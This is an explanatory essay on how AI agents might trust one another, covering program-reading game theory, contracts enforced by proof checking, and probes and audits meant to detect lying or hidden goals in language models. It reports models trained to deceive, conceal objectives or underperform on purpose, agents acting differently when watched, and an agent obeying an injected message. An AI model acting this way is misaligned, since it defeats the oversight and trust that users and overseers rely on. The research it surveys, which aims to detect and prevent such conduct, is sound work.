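Reading code doesn't guarantee cooperation, though. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that two programs that always refuse are also in equilibrium. CliqueBot is also brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two copies will refuse each other if one contains an extra comment, a note to human readers that the computer ignores. Barasz and colleagues compare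 a world of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A list of approved programs would help, but somebody would have to write it in advance, and the program still couldn't judge a partner that wasn't on it.

### Helping when a proof shows that the partner will help

A better program would respond to what its partner's code does, however the code is written. It could run the code to find out, but if the partner does the same, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes. Barasz and colleagues describe FairBot, which instead searches for a mathematical proof that its partner will help it. FairBot helps if it finds one and otherwise refuses. Defectors can't exploit FairBot as long as its rules of proof are sound, meaning they prove only true statements.

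It is less obvious what two FairBots will do, since each helps only if it can prove that the other will. Mutual help and mutual refusal both look consistent. Vladimir Slepnev proved that they help each other. If Ann and Ben each submit a FairBot, the argument runs as follows:

1. Ben's program helps if there is a proof that Ann's will. This is clear from its code.
2. Ann's program likewise helps if there is a proof that Ben's will.
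3. Suppose there were a proof that both help. It would include a proof that Ann's program helps and a proof that Ben's does, so by steps 1 and 2 both would help.
4. So if "both help" is provable, it is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, whenever the rules of proof can establish that a statement is true if it is provable, they can also prove the statement itself. So "both help" is provable.
6. Each program finds a proof, and both help.

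Löb's theorem justifies step 5, which looks invalid because showing that a statement would be true if it were provable doesn't normally prove it. The theorem's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the statement "both help", and let L be the sentence "If L is provable, then S is true". Logicians know how to construct such sentences in ordinary arithmetic.

Suppose L has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the rules can also prove that L is provable. L and "L is provable" together imply S, so S would also have a proof, and by step 4 S would be true. This argument proves that if L is provable, S is true. That is what L states, so the argument is a proof of L. Since a proof of L leads to a proof of S, S is provable.

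Whether two copies of a program help each other depends on how its rule is worded. A more trusting program might help unless it finds a proof that its partner will refuse. The same six steps, with "refuse" in place of "help", show that two such programs refuse each other.

Real programs can't search for a proof for ever, but Löb's theorem has a version for proofs of limited length, and two FairBots still help each other if the limit is high enough. This works even if they are written in different programming languages and use different rules of proof. Duclaux and colleagues have written the theory of such limited programs in Lean, the language that DeepMind's agents used for their proofs, so that a computer can check every step.

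FairBot's weakness is that it also helps programs that help everyone. PrudentBot, also from Barasz and colleagues, adds a second condition: it must be able to prove that its partner would refuse a program that always refuses. (For this search it needs the extra assumption that its basic rules contain no contradiction, which they can't prove about themselves.) With b = 3 and c = 1, the program on the left earns these payoffs against each partner:

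| | Always helps | Always refuses | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always helps** | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **Always refuses** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A population of FairBots can drift towards unconditional helping, as a population of reciprocators can. Once unconditional helpers exceed two thirds of the population, a defector earns more than a FairBot. PrudentBots defect against unconditional helpers, who therefore earn −1 among them and die out. PrudentBot thus uses proofs to prevent the drift, much as stern judging uses reputations.

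### Running the partner's code

Caspar Oesterheld showed in 2019 that programs can also simulate each other without looping forever. His program helps unconditionally in a small share of cases, say 5 per cent. Otherwise, it simulates its partner and copies what the partner does. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 runs on average, with a program that helps unconditionally, so every program before it in the chain helps too. A defector gets help only 5 per cent of the time, for an average payoff of 0.15, while two of Oesterheld's programs earn 2 each.

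Often only one side can run the other's code, and doing so costs money. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) imagine that Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant is honest, it makes a profit of $50,000, which she and Bobble share equally. If Bobble has told it to steal, Bobble gets all $150,000. Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the assistant in an isolated test environment and find out what it will do.

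If Alice always paid for the test, Bobble would always be honest, and then she would have no reason to pay. In the equilibrium with testing, each side therefore varies its choice:

- **Bobble cheats 7 per cent of the time.** At that rate, trusting the assistant blindly loses Alice an average of $7,000, which is exactly what the test costs.
- **Alice tests five times in six.** If she trusts blindly one time in six, cheating earns Bobble a sixth of $150,000. That is $25,000, the same as it earns by being honest.

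On average Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble $25,000, whereas both would get nothing if she walked away.

As with Frank's restaurant partners, the price of inspection determines how often Bobble cheats. If the test cost $1,000, Bobble would cheat 1 per cent of the time. Alice would still test five times in six, because that share depends only on what Bobble can gain. If the test cost more than $20,000, she would do better to walk away. A company that wants to be trusted therefore has a reason to pay for its customers' tests. If Alice gained even slightly by testing, she would always test and Bobble would always be honest.

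Kovařík and colleagues prove that letting one agent simulate the other makes both better off in a broad class of games where lack of trust in the simulated agent is the only obstacle to cooperation. In other games it can make both worse off, such as when cooperation depends on the simulated agent's privacy. Their model also assumes that the simulated agent can't tell when it is being simulated, or can't act on that knowledge. Otherwise it could be programmed to behave well only in simulations.

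Randomness is another difficulty, and it matters for language models because they usually choose their words partly at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers simulations that reveal only how likely an agent is to take each action. Alice would accept up to a 20 per cent chance of theft. Bobble could therefore set the chance just below 20 per cent, which would leave Alice with almost no gain from the deal and no reason to pay for the simulation.

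### Cooperation based on similarity

Exact copies are rare and proofs are hard to find, so *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) instead gives each program a single number that measures how much it differs from its partner. Each program can help if the number is low enough. This cooperation can be stable if the number responds to behaviour, because a program that switched to refusing would look less similar and lose its partner's help.

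Similarity may also matter because similar agents tend to make the same choice. Let s be the chance that a partner does whatever you do, and assume that it otherwise refuses. With b = 3 and c = 1, helping yields an average of 2s − (1 − s), or 3s − 1, while refusing yields 0. Helping is better when s exceeds one third, which is again c/b. Philosophers disagree about this reasoning. It holds under evidential decision theory, because your choice is evidence of your partner's. Under causal decision theory you should refuse, because only the effects of your choice count and your helping doesn't cause your partner to help.

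*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested how nine language models respond to a similarity score between 0 and 100 per cent in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always refused at 0, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80, and always helped at 100. GPT-5.4 mini refused at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 helped most often at 80, in 70 per cent of cases, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o mixed helping and refusing at every score.

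The researchers then told five of the models where the score supposedly came from. The ten sources included moral dilemmas, personality tests, expert-level exam questions, and sequences of random coin tosses and die rolls. The source made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the score came from random sequences. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised those scores as noise, and when the random score was 100, one of them still helped about 25 per cent of the time and the other 67 per cent. (People can be similarly superstitious. In a 2004 experiment, they were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.)

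The models also played each other using similarity scores computed from their actual answers. They achieved about 73 per cent of the gain from full cooperation when the score measured agreement on moral questions, but only 2 per cent when it measured agreement on the exam questions, where their answers differed widely. The exam figure rose to 62 per cent when each model instead read its partner's answers and explanations and rated the similarity itself. The models rated themselves as similar even to partners that had answered quite differently.

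These results are good for cooperation among the models tested but offer little protection against defectors. If a score doesn't depend on how an agent will act, a defector can have a high one, just as it can have a green beard. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, never helps, so with a high score it could exploit the models that trust such scores.

### Why a neural network is harder to read than a program

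The code that runs a language model is fairly short, but the model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Llama 3.3 70B has about 70 billion weights, so reading one per second would take over 2,200 years, and a reader would learn almost nothing from a single weight. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, early discussions of AI safety often assumed that advanced AI systems would instead have elegant designs that other such systems could read.

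CliqueBot's test still works on a neural network, because a computer can easily compare two agents' weights, instructions and tools, and attestation can show which model is running.

FairBot's test is much harder to apply. Running a network on one input shows only what it does with that input, while a proof that an agent will cooperate would have to cover every message and document it might read. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible sequences of 100 words, too many to test one by one. Mathematicians prove facts about infinitely many cases by finding a pattern in them. The pattern is easy to see in FairBot's few lines of code, but nobody knows how to find a comparable one in the weights of a large language model.

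Agents that can't read each other's code may still know something about each other. In Duclaux and colleagues' model of partial transparency, a program receives probabilities for which program its partner is. These could represent what an agent learns by questioning its partner or by knowing which company built the partner. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more information led to more cooperation, both in equilibrium and under replicator dynamics. The experiments used small programs, so they don't show how much one language model can learn about another. Duclaux and colleagues also warn that agents could use the information to collude.

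*Lean-Verified Handshake* (Ondras) proposes that all agents act through shared software that binds them to what they have declared they will do. The proof is about this software, which is short enough to analyse, so no one has to read the agents themselves.

### Proving each action instead of the agent

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that make payments, send documents and book services. The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which controls its only access to the outside world. The client and the agent's provider first agree on a contract in a formal language. Before each action, the Airlock works out what the agent must prove to show that the action will keep every clause of the contract, however outside services respond. The Airlock performs the action only if the agent supplies a correct proof. The Airlock can check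 a proof easily even when finding one is hard for the agent.

In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three hotel nights and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10 by an AI model that both sides have chosen. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee. The agent then tries the following:

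- **A hotel that pays the agency commission:** The hotel has no rating yet, so the agent can't prove that it qualifies. The chosen model then rates it 5, and asking again returns the same recorded rating.
- **A hotel rated 8, for €900:** The proof succeeds. The agent can now commit another €1,100, but it couldn't prove that a booking for €1,101 stays within the budget.
- **Sending the passport to a new address:** A message tells the agent to do this, and it obeys. The Airlock rejects the action because the address isn't the consulate's.
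- **Collecting the fee early:** The Airlock refuses until the agent can prove that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa. It then pays the agency without asking the family, who can't withhold the money.

If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock refunds the fee. It never detects that the agent is greedy or that the message about the passport is a trick.

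Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold at every moment of the contract, whatever the agent tries. The theorem is about the agent's actions and assumes nothing about its reasoning or motives, so it applies equally to a malicious agent and gives no evidence that an agent is honest. It does depend on several assumptions about everything around the agent:

- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
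- The contract's descriptions of the agent's tools cover everything that could happen while a tool is running.
- The Airlock runs as designed, and keeps to the contract between the agent's actions.
- The agent has no other way to affect the outside world.

The family is safe in practice only if the Airlock's records are also accurate, so that a recorded booking is a real one, and the clauses are strong enough to give the family the protection it wants.

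In CoopEval, a defector who had signed a contract could still defect and then be penalized. The Airlock prevents the breach, so for anything the contract covers, a defector has to behave like a cooperator, and the group doesn't need to tell the two apart before admitting a member.

Ciliberto and colleagues have published code for the system, along with definitions and proofs that Lean has checked. They haven't tested whether people can write such contracts, or whether agents can find the proofs, with reasonable effort. The published framework covers only one agent under one contract. They are leaving groups of agents, and agents that subcontract work to others, for a second paper.

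### Trusting the checker and trusting the specification

Anyone who relies on a proof has to trust both the software that checks it and the specification, the formal statement of what the proof is supposed to guarantee. Either can be wrong even if the other is correct.

Checkers have flaws, like the one that DeepMind's agents exploited. Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for bugs in widely used proof software and found seven ways to make a system called Rocq accept a proof of a false statement. He found no such flaw in Lean's official checker. Developers can repair these flaws, and a group can run the same proof through several checkers written by different people, so that a false proof has to pass all of them.

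Flaws in a specification are harder to find because the checker works perfectly and still gives the wrong assurance. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. The contract with the family allows a subtler kind of defection, and an agent that serves the agency will look for such gaps. It could book a hotel rated 7 that pays the agency a commission when one rated 9 costs the same, and could spend the full €2,000 when €1,200 would have been enough, and every proof would still be correct.

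A proof that the code matched its specification would not have prevented the collapse of the TerraUSD cryptocurrency in 2022, because the flaw was in the design. A program was supposed to keep each coin worth one dollar by letting holders exchange it for a dollar's worth of a second currency, Luna. The program ran as its designers intended, but it could maintain the coin's price only while people had confidence in Luna. When they lost that confidence, about $45 billion in market value disappeared in under a week.

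No proof checker can compare a specification with what people want. As future work, Ciliberto and colleagues propose using AI agents to explain a draft contract in plain language and look for absurd outcomes it would allow, so that the parties can correct it before signing. FairBot doesn't have this problem because its game defines helping as one of two possible outputs. A group that wants to admit only cooperators usually means something closer to "act in good faith towards the other members", which has no such definition.

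### Proving a claim without revealing the evidence

Agents may also need to prove claims about information they want to keep private. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose Ann can't tell red from green, and Ben claims that two balls that look identical to her have different colours. Ann holds one in each hand, puts them behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ben tells her whether she swapped them, and they repeat the test 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, he could only guess, and his chance of being right every time would be less than one in a million. If he is right every time, Ann knows that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red. Cryptographic versions use arithmetic instead of balls.

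CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* describes how companies might use such proofs. In its example, a manufacturer's agent is looking for a supplier, and another company's agent claims that the company's product meets the specification, its carbon footprint is low and its finances are sound. The records behind these claims are confidential. If a bank had digitally signed the company's accounts, the company's agent could prove that the signed accounts show debts of less than €1 million without revealing any other figure.

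This proof rules out a forged document or a false calculation, but it can't show that the bank's figures were right. It also covers only the supplier's present finances, so a solvent supplier could still take the money and deliver nothing. In principle, a company could use the same technique to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights. Like attestation, that would identify the model without showing whether it is honest.

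Cryptographers have used zero-knowledge proofs for decades, but a system that lets AI agents check each other's claims about the physical world is still at the planning stage. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI) announced its launch on 9 November 2026, with a £2.4 million grant from ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. CCTI hypothesises that such proofs will let agents reach agreements where people, or AI without cryptography, would not.

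The grant is part of ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, a programme of nearly £50 million on how AI agents can coordinate securely. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals*, the programme is to fund three research centres and up to 18 other teams, with grants of £100,000 to £3 million. Part of the research aims to replace security based on testing with provable guarantees. ARIA also plans an Arena, a physical space in the UK where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy, trade with each other, make payments and operate machines. Teams will compete there for prizes worth several million pounds, which should give their agents a reason to exploit any gap in what the others have proved.

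## Can interpretability show whether an AI is honest?

A contract can limit which hotels an agent books, but nobody knows how to specify good faith formally. Interpretability researchers look for signs of honesty in the numbers a neural network computes while producing its answer. If lying reliably left a trace there, the trace could reveal dishonesty, as blushing does in Frank's account. Checking for it requires access to the model's internals, which operators rarely give to strangers, so a group would usually have to rely on the developer or an outside auditor to run the test.

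### What should a test detect?

Suppose a travel agency's agent tells a family that a hotel has a pool, but the pool closed last week. The statement is a lie only if the agent believes the pool is closed, since *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement made by someone who believes it to be false. The agent may also want the family to book so that it earns a commission. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as an AI system systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. The agent could do that without lying, by truthfully saying that guests loved the pool last summer. A dishonest disposition is broader still, because it covers how the agent tends to behave across conversations. An agent that misleads customers whenever a commission is at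 stake may be honest in all its other conversations.

Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, argue that honesty is about more than true or sincere statements. In one example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary truthfully answers that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before. On their account, an act is honest towards someone to the extent that it gives them objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever the two are doing together. Breaking a promise or cheating at a game is therefore dishonest even if nobody says anything false.

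Their account also covers a swindler who tells the truth and helps her victim for months so that she can later steal the victim's money. Each act is honest by itself but dishonest as part of the plan, so a lie detector might find nothing before the theft. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues add that honesty applies only to something we can sensibly treat as a person, while a tool can only be reliable. They also say that an honest agent may still do the wrong thing, for example by telling a murderer where the intended victim is hiding.

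Their account comes close to what a cooperative group wants from its members, but most tests cover only lies, which are easier to produce in a laboratory than strategic deception. Smith and colleagues also point out that a lie detector could expose some plans indirectly, if investigators question a model after the event and test whether it believes its answers.

### How a linear probe works

The usual instrument is a linear probe, which researchers build in four steps:

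1. **Record activations.** A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through dozens of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of thousands of numbers, called activations. The researchers choose a layer and save the activations for many replies.
2. **Label the examples.** They mark each reply as honest or deceptive.
3. **Fit the weights.** A computer finds a weight for each activation, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for deceptive replies and low for honest ones.
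4. **Set a threshold.** The researchers score a separate set of ordinary replies and choose a threshold that only a few of them, often 1 per cent, exceed.

If h₁ to h_d are the activations, w₁ to w_d the weights and b a constant, the score is

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b.

The standard version turns this score, s, into a probability of deception, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) uses it as the baseline.

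In a network with only two activations, these might average 3 and 1 in deceptive replies, and 1 and 2 in honest ones. A simple way to choose the weights is to subtract the honest averages from the deceptive ones, which gives 2 and −1. Setting b to −2.5 puts a score of zero halfway between the two groups. A new reply with activations 2.5 and 1 then scores 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 − 2.5 = 1.5, which the formula converts to an 82 per cent probability of deception. But if the researchers set the threshold at 2, which 1 per cent of ordinary replies exceed, they would not flag this reply.

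Researchers often report AUROC, a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

### The 2025 probe

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues tried this method in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Their training examples combined factual statements with instructions either to be honest or to deceive. Cooney and colleagues' reconstruction leaves out the last five words of each statement and trains the probe on the five tokens before the gap. The score for a full reply is the average of the probe's scores for all its tokens.

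The test settings included role-play, deliberate underperformance and two versions of an insider-trading story in which the model plays a trading bot that receives an illegal tip. If the model trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reuses four of these settings.

The probe did very well, with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 according to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026). Its reported detection rate was at least 96 per cent at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. But when Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe, they could match that rate only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, but the method called for each reply's average score. Correcting the threshold lowered detection in the role-play setting from 96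 to 73.2 per cent. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves warned that thresholds were unstable and that a small change, such as reading a different layer, could greatly alter the share of lies caught.

Even by the corrected figure, the probe does far better than people's impressions of strangers. But that figure comes from models that were playing a part, and a group would need the probe to detect lies that nobody had asked for.

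### New lies, old probes

*Liars' Bench* (Kieron Kretschmar, Walter Laurito and colleagues, 2025) collects several kinds of lies from several models. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on other examples of deception and tested them on four of its settings. This table gives their results for Mistral Small 3.1, reading a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. In the last column, they trained a fresh probe on half of the examples from the same setting and tested it on the other half, after a follow-up question about deception:

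| What the model lies about | AUROC, probe trained on other lies | AUROC, probe trained on the same setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Its own identity, such as being human** | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| **The user's gender, which it has learned to keep secret** | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| **The answer to a dangerous multiple-choice question** | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| **Whether it knows how to do something dangerous** | 0.13 | 0.95 |

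The last column shows that the lies were detectable from the agent's internal activity. A probe trained on other lies often misclassified them, and in the bottom row it scored an honest reply as more deceptive than a lie 87 per cent of the time. Reversing its scores would correct that row but make the first row wrong. A group could train a good probe if it already had labelled examples of an agent's lies, but it wouldn't have them when screening an unfamiliar agent.

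Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared lies that models tell on instruction with lies they learned in training. They trained 13 models to hold a secret and deny it. One believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form, but it denies knowing the user's gender if the user asks.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The 2025 probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on lies the model was instructed to tell to 0.52 on lies it was trained to tell. A new probe, which reads the activations while the model answers the question "did you lie?", had a smaller drop, from 0.81 to 0.65. The 2025 probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, meaning it scored a random lie above a random honest reply about 75% of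 the time, but a threshold set on ordinary replies no longer separated the two.

The best detector, another AI that read the model's written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This detector had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only the lies where the reasoning revealed the secret.

More training on lies doesn't necessarily help a detector catch new kinds of lies. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained whole models, instead of probes, to report whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lies that appeared in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. A detector trained on one type of claimed inability worked well on another, but one trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors had learned the surface features of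 each setting. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 or 0.99 with no special training when asked whether there had been a lie.

### What has the probe learned?

A probe learns any pattern that separates its two sets of examples, and dishonesty may not be the only difference between them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which the true answer lacks a feature that true answers usually have. In one, the model must add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets. It gives either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. A probe that has learned to detect disobedience will flag the true answer. In a second test, the false answer is the more likely one, and in a third, the model is given a character who privately believes something false.

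Each of the eight earlier probes that von Klinski and colleagues examined failed at least one of these three tests. Many also failed when a model played a flat-earther or a medieval physician, especially when the true and false answers followed the same description of the character. A new linear probe passed all three tests and did best overall. It was trained on elementary facts, with examples that included correct answers that went against the instructions, so the flaw seems to lie more in the training examples than in linear probes themselves.

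*The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a similar confusion. If a model answers truthfully in every training example, the true answer and the answer it is about to give are always the same, so a probe can learn to track either. When the model later answered falsely, probes trained this way had AUROCs near zero, meaning they ranked almost everything backwards. Probes trained on a mixture of truthful and deceptive contexts reached an AUROC of 1.

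### The best results so far

The strongest evidence for probes comes from *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), in which Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues assembled 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, about half of them containing a statement that contradicted something the model already knew. They trained probes, including some that read many layers and tokens at once, on these conversations and tested them on agents using tools for programming and office-style tasks. Some agents also had instructions to secretly complete a harmful or unauthorised side task.

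After each action, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for. They supplied the answer "no", then "yes", and compared the probe's scores for the two. In one set of tasks, the probe's best AUROC was 0.987, against 0.977 for the best AI monitor that read only the agent's actions. The difference was larger at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. For the largest Qwen model, a probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the suspect steps than a monitor running on Kimi K3, and it was much cheaper to run. The results kept improving with more training data.

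These probes could also distinguish between two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal when only one of them had it. A reader could not have told from the transcripts which model was lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' work, and the probes' AUROC was above 0.9 for five of the eight. They got nearly the same median result without a probe, by comparing how likely each model was to admit or deny that it had lied, so for these models reading the activations added little to what the output probabilities showed.

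Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to behave normally with users on the free plan. The probe caught 94 per cent of the model's denials of this goal to business customers, at a false positive rate of 2 per cent, but flagged only 2 per cent of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may "believe" its denial while it is playing the harmless character. An examiner who tested the model before admission only as a free user would have learned almost nothing about how it behaves with business customers.

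False alarms are a further problem, which a high AUROC can hide. If two of 100 honest replies score higher than all 100 deceptive ones, and the other 98 score lower, the AUROC is 0.98. Yet a threshold that allows only one false alarm catches none of the deceptive replies, while a threshold that allows two catches them all. *AgentDecept* (2026) found a milder case in tests of agents under pressure. For falsified reports, the AUROC was 0.979, but the probe caught only 56.8 per cent of cases at a false positive rate of 2 per cent, and 18.9 per cent at 1 per cent.

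That probe also read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as researchers replayed the Gemini agents' transcripts through it. It therefore detected how GLM represented Gemini's conduct, which can help an investigator but isn't direct evidence of what Gemini believed.

### The shortage of known lies

To measure how well a detector works, researchers need replies they know are lies. They usually ask a model a question neutrally, ask it again under an instruction or pressure to lie, and compare the answers. For example, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses labels from Liars' Bench that count a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and got something wrong that it otherwise gets right.

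Smith and colleagues explain that such labels can mislead because a model may only have learned a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be planning to fool its owner, or may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably also acting on a learned reflex, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. A detector that works on such reflexes may still miss planned deception.

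Another doubt is whether a model in these tests is lying or playing a role. In one popular test, the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own rigid posture, as if in a novel, before assuring the President that all was well. It may have been writing fiction rather than trying to deceive the user. Most of the newer models that Smith and colleagues asked called such prompts unconvincing.

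A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini was very hard to talk out of the idea. Its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere, though a researcher who compared it with Gemini's usual answer would label it a lie.

A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer is sometimes open about it. When Gemma 3 27B was told that a correct answer would help to build a biological weapon and that it must reply with a single letter, it chose a wrong letter and then often explained that it had done so on purpose.

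Mistakes in the labels add to these problems. Cooney and colleagues had an AI check the answers that Liars' Bench treats as correct in a setting of this kind. The AI disagreed in 34 per cent of the cases labelled as lies and 13 per cent of those labelled honest. Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their own labels, and about a quarter changed.

A model sometimes states in its written reasoning that it intends to deceive, which can settle whether it is lying. But a detector tested only on those cases may fail when a model lies without stating that intention. Cooney and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as circular. To show that a model is lying, researchers must first show that it believes the opposite, which is already a form of lie detection, so they can study only lies that some method has already exposed.

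The same difficulty makes failures hard to interpret. One of Hollinsworth and colleagues' eight models secretly underperforms at mathematics, and their probe did little better than chance on its denials (AUROC 0.63). The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model underperforming. The researchers infer that without the example the model may not have known that it underperformed, in which case its denial wasn't a lie and the probe was right. They offer other evidence for this, but if researchers could always explain a miss this way, no result would count against a probe.

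### Searching for a planted objective

An audit looks for a disposition rather than a single lie. In the best-known exercise, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a secret goal and refuse to admit it. The goal was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, by exploiting their known biases. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. Marks and colleagues report that the three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The comparison doesn't show how much access to the weights helped, because the training data also held clues.

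In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) searched for hidden behaviour on a larger scale. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and then trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

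With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. Success rose most, to 58 per cent, when a second AI wrote many openings of texts for the model to continue outside its usual role as an assistant, which doesn't require looking inside the model. Tools that read or altered the activations raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. They made almost no difference with models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, which pushed the activations towards honesty, lowered overall success to 22.3 per cent.

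Some tools produced useful evidence when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them separately, but the investigator often didn't use those tools, couldn't pick out the useful evidence, or failed to draw the right conclusion from it. A better investigator might get more from the same tools.

Asking a model to confess is also unreliable. Cooney and colleagues asked the original Llama 3.3 70B, the base model for AuditBench, about four of the hidden behaviours. It confessed in 17.5 to 20 per cent of cases, though nobody had trained it to have any of them. In April 2026 Anthropic described a possible remedy, the introspection adapter, an add-on that trains a model to report behaviours it learned in earlier training. Anthropic says it also works on models trained in very different ways.

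Audits like these can't yet produce a figure that a group could put in a certificate. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied deliberate underperformance with ten models and a single team of searchers, and it states that it gives no quantitative guarantees. Several methods that examine a model's internals looked promising only after the researchers knew which models were underperforming. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that most audits test for behaviours that somebody planted by narrow training, and it is unclear whether a tool that finds these will also find behaviours that arise on their own.

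### Assurance or one layer among several?

Anthropic's *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents* gives a reason for optimism. It may be very hard for a model to act deceptively without "thinking" about deception, and if so, its activations could reveal the deception whatever it writes. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal of making interpretability able to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

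Some later results fit this hope. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models and found that detectors of instructed lies worked better on more capable ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes improved with larger models and with more data. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe built on Qwen models also detected deception in two other model families, and that the signal carried over across languages. If deception looks much the same in every network, examples from models researchers can study might be enough to test a model they know nothing about.

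Neel Nanda leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and is one of the field's founders, but he doesn't expect interpretability to produce guarantees. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) argues that no current line of research, including interpretability, will yield highly reliable ways to check systems far more intelligent than people. Researchers may find evidence of deception, but Nanda sees no rigorous way to prove its absence, because they can't know what they have missed. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision, a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking, is probably dead.

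Nanda still wants the research to continue, as one layer of defence among several. A probe can catch some of what a monitor reading the transcript misses if the two make different mistakes. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) warns that detectors can also fail under deliberate pressure. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends using its method as one of several checks in an audit.

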